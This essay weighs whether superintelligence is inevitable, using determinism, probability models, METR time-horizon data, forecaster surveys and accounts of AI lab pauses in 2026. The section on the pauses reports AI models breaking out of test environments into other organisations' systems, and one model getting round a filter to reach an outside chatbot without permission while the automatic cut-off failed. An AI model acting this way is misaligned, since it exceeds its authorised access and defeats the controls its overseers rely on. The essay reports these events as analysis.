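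Adding a purpose to history doesn't remove the difficulty either, because accelerationists must then show that history has this purpose and that nothing can divert it. "If history is heading for superintelligence and nothing can divert it, superintelligence will come" is certainly true as a conditional, but that doesn't make its conclusion certain. Similarly, every widow must once have married, but it doesn't follow that any particular woman had to marry.

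A physical determinist can say that superintelligence is certain to come, but determinism doesn't support the separate claim that it will come whatever people choose. Even if the state of the universe in 1500 fixed everything that has happened since, people's decisions were among the causes, and different decisions would have had different effects. The ancient Stoics met this problem in the idle argument, which held that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor.

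### How the belief helps itself along

The belief that superintelligence is inevitable can also make it more likely. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes it has a strong reason to build it first, and that companies and governments then push one another on. If artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" have come to believe that it is. The two-outcome example of the believing and doubting investors works the same way, but without governments.

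In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put in money because the technology seems near, researchers move to the companies that have the money, and governments delay regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. Other approaches to AI then lose people and funding, so the possible futures narrow until they match the prediction. In his view, executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

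In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) similarly objects that mainstream discussion now treats it as settled that AI will bring enormous changes "to which we can only adapt".

O'Sullivan is right that executives profit from the belief, but they could profit from it whether or not it is true. And if money makes the prediction come true, the prediction is a good one for as long as the money lasts. O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is who benefits from making us believe the technology is coming, not whether it is coming, but someone deciding whether to prepare for it needs to answer both questions.

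He does show that the process depends on decisions, and he suggests alternatives. Citizens' assemblies could decide on particular uses of AI, the public could own some of the computing power, developers could be required to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, and treaties could limit the most dangerous research. Of these, only the treaties would also bind developers' rivals abroad, and the best argument for inevitability depends on those rivals.

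### Rivals, rewards and memory

That case rests on two claims and doesn't require a law of history or a purpose. The first is Vinge's argument that when one government stops, a rival will carry on because the rewards are so large. The second is that nobody can eliminate knowledge of a technique once thousands of engineers have it. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, but its physicists still knew how to make them. So people who want to prevent superintelligence have to succeed every year, because it only has to be built once.

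Suppose that each year, if nobody has yet built superintelligence, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will. The chance that nobody builds it in 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so the chance that someone does is about 92 per cent. Over a century, it is more than 99 per cent. These figures hold as long as the yearly chance stays at 5 per cent, even if nobody is especially determined or clever.

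Now suppose that the chance is 5 per cent in the first year but halves every year after that, to 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on. The total chance then stays just under 10 per cent however long anyone waits, so the builders will probably never succeed.

The general rule is that an event is certain to happen eventually if its yearly chances, added together, grow without limit, and otherwise it may never happen. But "eventually" can be a long time. If the chance is 5 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the event is certain to happen eventually, but the chance that it happens within 50 years is only about 20 per cent, and that chance takes more than half a million years to reach 50 per cent. A politician who heard that superintelligence was inevitable in this sense could reasonably give priority to other issues.

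The mathematics behind the case for inevitability is sound, but it rests on the empirical assumption that the chance of building superintelligence persists. Knowing the technique doesn't guarantee this. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists later cloned monkeys, but there is still no verified case of a cloned person. Many countries ban human cloning, and few people would gain much from it. The rewards from AI are far larger. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls Anthropic's recent IPO a blockbuster, and having new shareholders will make it harder for the company to stop pursuing AI.

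The yearly chance could also rise as chips get cheaper and AI systems do more of the research. Or it could fall enough to matter without reaching zero. If an agreement cut it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the cumulative chance over 50 years would drop from 92 to about 39 per cent. How fast the yearly chance is changing, and in which direction, is an empirical question.

### From twelve hours to a working month

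The most popular source of evidence is a chart made by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers give a model many tasks that people have also done, and measure each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

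A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table shows when each trend would reach a working month.

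| Starting point | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours in February 2026 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 12 hours in February 2026 | 196 days | 2 years | February 2028 |
| 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months | April 2027 |

The first two rows start from the same model and end more than a year apart, only because one uses data from 2024 onwards and the other goes back to 2019. In the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, the slower trend would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to about 25, and the faster one to about 60, so a working week falls in between. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

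METR has repeatedly warned about these numbers. It considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time. An employee who failed at half of her month-long projects would soon lose her job, but she might be worth keeping if she cost almost nothing and did each project in an afternoon.

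Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The November update added some that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't find any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

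Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the problem is more fundamental. He compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies, which is messier than a test. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolated trend, widening the gap between them. This is the best current evidence for a slow forecast, because companies build things through real work, not benchmarks. But it covers only a few months, and hardly any of it comes from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

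METR, however, found evidence for a fast forecast when its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, which is the loop that Good described in 1965.

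The measurement has serious gaps. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the report on trust. The index behind the figure again consists of tasks that are easy to check. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but said it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. One doubling of speed also can't show whether the acceleration will last.

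The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, less than a year away. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

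A larger group of experts is much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median forecast was 2050.

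Those two answers imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). A constant chance of about 2.1 per cent a year would produce that figure and 79 per cent by 2100, which is almost exactly what the experts said. So their answers seem to fit the steady yearly chance that the case for inevitability requires. But a group's medians can't strictly be multiplied like this, and other patterns would fit the same two numbers.

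Fisher and Severini point out that people who agree to answer surveys about artificial general intelligence probably take the idea seriously already, which could make the surveys' dates too early. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects the opposite error in its own panel, because recent AI systems have done better on benchmarks than the median expert expected.

These forecasters disagree about dates, but none of their forecasts depends on the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. The median expert gives a one in five chance that even by 2100 the panel won't agree that the technology exists. Mowshowitz thinks the likely result is that everyone dies, but he also writes, "We could stop the labs."

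### The pauses of 2026

Some labs did briefly pause part of their training. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, explained how the company would strengthen its safeguards and pace its work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to part of its training. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

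On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round a weak filter and consulted an outside chatbot without permission while trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The automatic cut-off then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

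OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. When OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models, it decided to keep them off the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It had also planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still lists the model among those the company had held back, and acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

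These events count against Land's "brake failure" argument. He said in 2017 that the time to decide runs out before anyone can act, but here people noticed a problem, argued about it and acted within days. When the automatic cut-off didn't work, somebody used another way to stop it. OpenAI also gave up the income from a model it had already built, which is difficult to explain if owners can only do what profit requires. OpenAI might reply that releasing an unsafe model would have cost it more. That may well be true, but it would mean that profit sometimes requires slowing down.

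They are much weaker evidence against Vinge's argument about rivals. The two OpenAI pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, which they didn't, they would have added only about 7 per cent to the 11 months in the first row of the table. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. METR found that Anthropic was speeding up in the same months that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down.

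Amodei made that request on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but it can't do the other two alone. Sam Altman agreed, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AI executives as jointly calling for a slowdown. This would be an odd request from a helpless industry, but one would expect it from companies that fear each other, because each would rather slow down together than alone.

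The United States government declined to help. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI. That same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His refusal makes the yearly chance higher than it might have been, so the forecast should go up. But it is an elected government's decision, which a later government could reverse, and Trump wouldn't have needed to refuse if nobody could slow AI down.

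### When every delay is friction

A believer in inevitability could easily reply that the pauses, the shelved model and even a future treaty only delay superintelligence and can't prevent it.

In physics, friction is a measurable force that can prevent motion as well as slow it. A heavy box on a gentle slope will stay in place indefinitely if the surface is rough enough. So anyone who calls treaties friction should also say how strong that friction is and how strong the push toward superintelligence is. Otherwise, "friction" is just a label for whatever they have failed to predict so far.

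Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out. The prediction that someone will eventually build superintelligence gives no date, so it rules nothing out. Evidence can't refute it, just as evidence can't refute the prediction that someone will eventually prove that ghosts exist.

A believer can make the claim testable, though the test is slow, by stating the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year. Suppose one person thinks the chance is a constant 5 per cent a year, another thinks it starts at 5 per cent and halves every year, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without superintelligence, the observer should think the second person is about 60 per cent likely to be right. After 50 years without it, that should rise to about 92 per cent.

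Both sides could test the claim sooner by looking at the supposed causes of inevitability instead of waiting to see whether superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks rivals make restraint useless could predict that no agreement to limit AI development among the countries that make or buy most of the advanced chips will hold for five years. If one did hold, with inspections, and models stopped improving during that time, he should lower his estimate of the yearly chance of superintelligence. If he dismissed those five years as another temporary delay, it would be fair to ask how long a pause would change his estimate.

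People who deny inevitability should also say what evidence would change their minds. If choices matter, as they claim, serious attempts at restraint should measurably slow progress. If the main governments controlled chips and inspected data centres, and METR's time horizon still doubled every few months, that would be strong evidence that secret or scattered work can replace the big laboratories. Someone who doubts the forecast rather than inevitability could pick one of METR's judgment tasks and agree, for example, to change their mind when a model designs a test that METR's own staff would use.

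Both sides would have to agree on what would count as the forecast coming true. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence. The model had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but only 62.7 per cent with the neutral software that the organisers use to compare companies. Live Science reports that the organisers don't regard even a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. If forecasters can choose the definition after seeing the result, they can claim at any time that they were right.

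Even if everyone agreed that superintelligence had arrived, that wouldn't prove it had been inevitable, just as winning the lottery doesn't prove that the winner was bound to win. To know whether it was inevitable, people would need to know what would have happened if they had tried hard to prevent it, and so far no government has tried.
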